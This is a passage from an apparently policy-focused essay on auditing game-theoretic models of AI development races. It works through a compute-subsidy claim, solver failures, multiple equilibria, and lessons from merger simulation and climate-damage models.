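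6. Have a second person solve the model again from its written description, with other code and preferably another method. This takes days or weeks and catches programming errors and gaps in the description.

The best-known success of the sixth check comes from economics. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of countries with public debt above 90 per cent of national income shrank by an average of 0.1 per cent a year. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the figure and found average growth of 2.2 per cent. Part of the difference came from a spreadsheet formula that skipped five countries, but more came from choices about which years to leave out and how to weight countries.

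AI tools make it much less work to solve a model a second time. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output personally. But if the same tool writes both programs from the same description, both may contain the same error from misreading it, so the second person should derive the equilibrium conditions independently.

### An audit of one claim

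The claim to check is that a government subsidy to one of two equal AI companies raises total racing effort, measured in units of compute. The first model is a lottery contest for a prize of 1. Company 1 pays c₁ = 1 per unit of effort, and company 2 pays c₂, which the subsidy lowers from 1 to as little as 0.1.

The first check settles the matter for this model. Let X be total effort. Each company raises its effort until the extra chance of winning equals the cost:

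x₂ / X² = c₁ and x₁ / X² = c₂

Adding the two equations gives 1/X = c₁ + c₂, so total effort is 1/(c₁ + c₂). The equilibrium is unique, and lowering either cost raises the total. The remaining checks on this version can only test the solver.

| c₂ | Company 1's effort | Company 2's effort | Total effort | Plain best-response iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | converges |
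| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.667 | converges |
| 0.3 | 0.178 | 0.592 | 0.769 | converges |
| 0.2 | 0.139 | 0.694 | 0.833 | depends on the starting guess |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.826 | 0.909 | does not converge |

Plain iteration becomes unreliable when c₂ falls to 0.25, because it begins to fail from some starting guesses. Below about 0.17, it never settles at the equilibrium.

The solver failures described earlier would mislead a policymaker. At c₂ = 0.2, the solver can alternate between total efforts of 0.69 and 0.14. Their average, 0.42, is less than the total without a subsidy. At c₂ = 0.1, the solver can stop with both companies at zero effort, as if the subsidy had ended the race. The second check catches both errors, because at those points a company could gain a lot by changing its effort. Moving halfway to the best response at each step gives the correct totals.

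The result also depends on whether we measure effort or the companies' own spending. At c₂ = 0.1, total effort is 82 per cent higher than without the subsidy, but that spending falls from half the prize to about a sixth of it.

The next parameter to check is the exponent r on effort, which the lottery contest fixes at 1. Raising r to 1.5 makes the contest more decisive. Total effort is then 0.75 without a subsidy. At c₂ = 0.5, the first-order conditions give a total of 0.87, which seems to support the claim, but this solution is not an equilibrium because company 1 would lose 0.028 and do better by quitting.

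Below c₂ = 0.63 the game has no pure equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, company 2 always makes an effort of 0.529, while company 1 sometimes stays out and otherwise makes an effort of one third. Total effort averages 0.529 × (1 + c₂), which is 0.79 at c₂ = 0.5 and 0.58 at c₂ = 0.1. A subsidy of more than about 58 per cent lowers total effort because company 1 stays out so often.

The fifth check replaces the ratio of efforts with their difference, using the logistic formula with sensitivity k. With constant unit costs, equal companies in the difference contest either do nothing or have no pure equilibrium, so both contests use a cost of c × x²/2 for effort x, as in the earlier comparison. Total effort in the ratio form is then (c₁ × c₂)^(−1/4). In the difference form, each company's marginal cost of effort equals k × p × (1 − p) at equilibrium, where p is company 2's chance of winning.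 These conditions reduce to one equation with one solution, and a search over each company's whole range of efforts found no profitable deviation at the values shown.

| c₂ | Ratio form | Difference form, k = 2 | Difference form, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 1.53 | 1.29 |

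In the last column, a discount of 20 per cent raises total effort, but any discount between about 38 and 90 per cent lowers it. Outside observers would find it hard to tell whether k is 2 or 3, because from an even start, an extra 0.1 units of effort raises a company's chance of winning to 55 per cent when k = 2 and to 57 per cent when k = 3.

The original claim fails, but a narrower one passes and can be proved. When costs are equal, each company's best response does not change, to first order, with the other's effort, because one company's gain in the chance of winning is exactly the other's loss. A small subsidy therefore raises the effort of the company that receives it and, to first order, leaves its rival's effort unchanged. This holds for any smooth contest that treats the two companies alike and has a stable interior equilibrium. The defensible conclusion is that a small subsidy to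 one of two equal companies raises total effort, while a large one can raise or lower it, depending on how decisive the race is.

### Stating an effect when there are several equilibria

If a model has several equilibria, a policy has an effect at each one. In the safety game described earlier, two laboratories choose safety levels and a policy lever t raises their best responses. At t = 0 the stable equilibria are at 0.007 and 0.993.

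| Way of stating the effect on safety | Raise t from 0 to 0.1 | Raise t from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible levels afterwards | 0.022 or 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Change if players do not switch unless their equilibrium disappears | +0.004 to +0.015 | +0.006 to +0.992 |
| Change if players may switch | −0.97 to +0.99 | +0.006 to +0.992 |
| Worst case before and after | 0.007 and 0.022 | 0.007 and 0.999 |

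A range across the equilibria is the most complete result to report, but it can be too wide to use, as with the entry that runs from −0.97 to +0.99. The range also mixes the effect of the lever with the effect of players changing their expectations.

A finding about the sign of an effect is more useful if it holds at every equilibrium. Raising t from 0 to 0.1 increases safety at both stable equilibria but reduces it from 0.50 to 0.33 at the unstable one. A researcher may reasonably leave out the unstable equilibrium, because players would drift away from it, but should say so.

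Judging policies by their worst case suits a government that cares more about avoiding a disaster than about a typical improvement. This criterion favours policies that remove the bad equilibrium. The smaller increase in t barely improves the worst case, while the larger one improves it greatly. The experimental race of Fernández Domingos and Han has a similar threshold if players can only be always safe or always unsafe. A policy that raised the maximum risk of a setback for unsafe play from 0.6 to 0.9 would leave both equilibria in place. Above 0.921, only the safe one remains.

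Economists developed ways to work with sets of equilibria because they faced the same problem in real markets. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, studied which airlines serve which routes. A route may support either of two airlines but not both, and the theory does not determine which one enters. They therefore calculated bounds on the probability of each outcome rather than assuming which airline would enter. The lower bound is the probability that the outcome is the only equilibrium, and the upper bound is the probability that it is an equilibrium, whether or not others exist. They kept every set of parameter values whose bounds were consistent with the observed routes, and used those sets to predict the effects of repealing a law that restricted flights from a Dallas airport.

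The same bounds work for RAND's game. Suppose an analyst thought that c was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, which is purely an illustration. With the other numbers as before, restraint by both countries has these probabilities:

| Rule for the shared cost | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Either country accelerates (RAND) | 0% | 80% |
| An accelerating country gets there first | 20% | 73% |
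| The cost doubles if both accelerate | 80% | 80% |

The width of the range in each row measures how much the result depends on trust, diplomacy or habit, which the model does not describe. The differences between rows come from the choice of formula. A briefing that gave a single probability would hide both kinds of variation.

Listing every equilibrium is often too much work in a larger model, but the economist Mar Reguant showed in 2016 how to find the range of outcomes without doing so. The method treats the equilibrium conditions as constraints, maximises the outcome and then minimises it. A local search could stop too early and report too narrow a range, so the method is safest with an optimiser that can certify that it has found the true extremes. For a race model, this means simplifying or approximating the formulas so that such an optimiser can handle them.

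### How merger and climate economists handled the problem

Competition authorities use merger simulation to predict how prices would change if two firms joined. The economist estimates demand, assumes how firms set prices, and solves for the equilibrium with and without the merger. Small choices in the estimation can change the predicted prices a lot, as Knittel and Metaxoglou found with car makers. The assumed shape of the demand curve can also have a large effect. Suppose a product costs 1 to make, sells for 2, and loses 2 per cent of its sales for each 1 per cent rise in price. After a merger, some of the customers lost to a price rise switch to the new partner's product, so the merged firm still profits from them. This affects pricing in the same way as a higher production cost. If the effect is worth 0.1 per unit, a straight-line demand curve gives a price rise of 0.05. A curve on which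 the 2 per cent figure holds at every price gives 0.20, although the two curves fit today's price and sales equally well. Crooke, Froeb and colleagues (1999) found large differences of this kind in *Effects of Assumed Demand Form on Simulated Postmerger Equilibria*.

Merger economists could also compare forecasts with what happened. *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (Peters 2006) did this for five airline mergers of the 1980s and found that the standard methods generally did not predict ticket prices accurately. Much of the error arose because costs or the firms' conduct had not followed the supply-side assumptions.

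Supporters of merger simulation replied that an expert who does not simulate still has a model, but an unstated one. Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004), in *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, defended simulation as evidence provided the model fits the industry and explains its past. Race models cannot yet meet that condition. They also lack a safeguard found in merger disputes, where the other side can hire economists to find the model's weak points. A government could add this safeguard by paying a second team to try to overturn policy advice based on a race model.

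Climate economists had an even harder case because they were forecasting damage that nobody had seen. Their models combine the economy and the climate to estimate the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2010 a US government working group used three such models and published a central value of 21 dollars. It also published values of 5 and 35 dollars, using a higher and a lower discount rate respectively, which is the rate at which the models reduce the weight of future harm. For a fourth value, 65 dollars, it used the central discount rate but allowed for much worse damage than expected.

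Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, called economic models of climate change "close to useless" for policy. Pindyck objected that modellers chose the discount rate more or less freely, although the results depended heavily on it, and that the formula linking temperature to economic loss had no basis in theory or data. The models also gave policymakers no information about a catastrophe, which Pindyck considered the most important outcome, and their precise results hid these weaknesses. Similar objections apply to AI race models, where the modeller chooses the payoff from disaster, the contest function and the link between safety spending and safety.

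The users' best defence was that agencies had to weigh the costs of fuel-economy rules against the benefits. A US appeals court ruled in 2007 that they could not leave out the benefit of lower emissions just because estimates varied, since that amounted to valuing it at zero. This justifies using some number, but it does not show that the number was close to right, and the later record suggests that it was not. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency published a new central value of 190 dollars, far outside the 2010 range. Rerunning the same three models with different inputs had not shown how much new formulas and evidence would change the estimate.

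This defence is weaker for race models. A regulator who must compare costs and benefits needs a figure for the cost of carbon emissions, but a government deciding whether to tax compute or verify an agreement can often decide on other grounds, such as expert judgement and engineering evidence, and use a model to find out which facts the decision depends on.

### When policy cannot wait

The most useful checks on a small model are fast, and the slow ones matter most for decisions that are hard to undo. Delay can do harm, since it keeps the current policy in place, and AI companies can change course within weeks, so a month of checking could leave the advice out of date.

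| If the decision is | For example | Checks to finish first | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy to reverse | a trial subsidy for safety work | search for a proof; profitable deviations; several starts, move orders and step sizes | a day |
| costly to reverse | a tax on compute | also sweeps in both directions, a second contest function and a second risk formula | one to two weeks |
| very hard to reverse | merging laboratories, or a treaty that fixes their speed | also a search for every equilibrium and an independent solution by a second team | a month or more |

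The checks in the table are needed only if the model affects the decision. If a government would choose the same policy whatever the model's result, it can skip them, but it should not then cite the model as a reason for the policy.

Within a row, the researcher should start with the check most likely to overturn the claim. For a small game, that is often a change of formula, despite its place in the list of six. Changing the cost rule in RAND's game takes a page of algebra and shows that the role of verification depends on how the cost arises. For a model with dozens of equations, it is better to start by searching for profitable deviations, because there is no point in studying how a false equilibrium responds to a tax.

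If there isn't time to run every check, the researcher can limit the claim to the cases that have passed. In the subsidy example, an official with one day would have a proof for the lottery contest and a warning that the result for large subsidies is untested in other contests. That would support a small trial but not a 90 per cent discount.

A government can also prefer policies that depend less on which model is right. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, asks for the tools to slow down and leaves the decision to use them for later. In RAND's game, those tools would help where countries would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same. Where racing is the only equilibrium, verification alone would change nothing. The countries would also need a penalty for accelerating that exceeded the gain.
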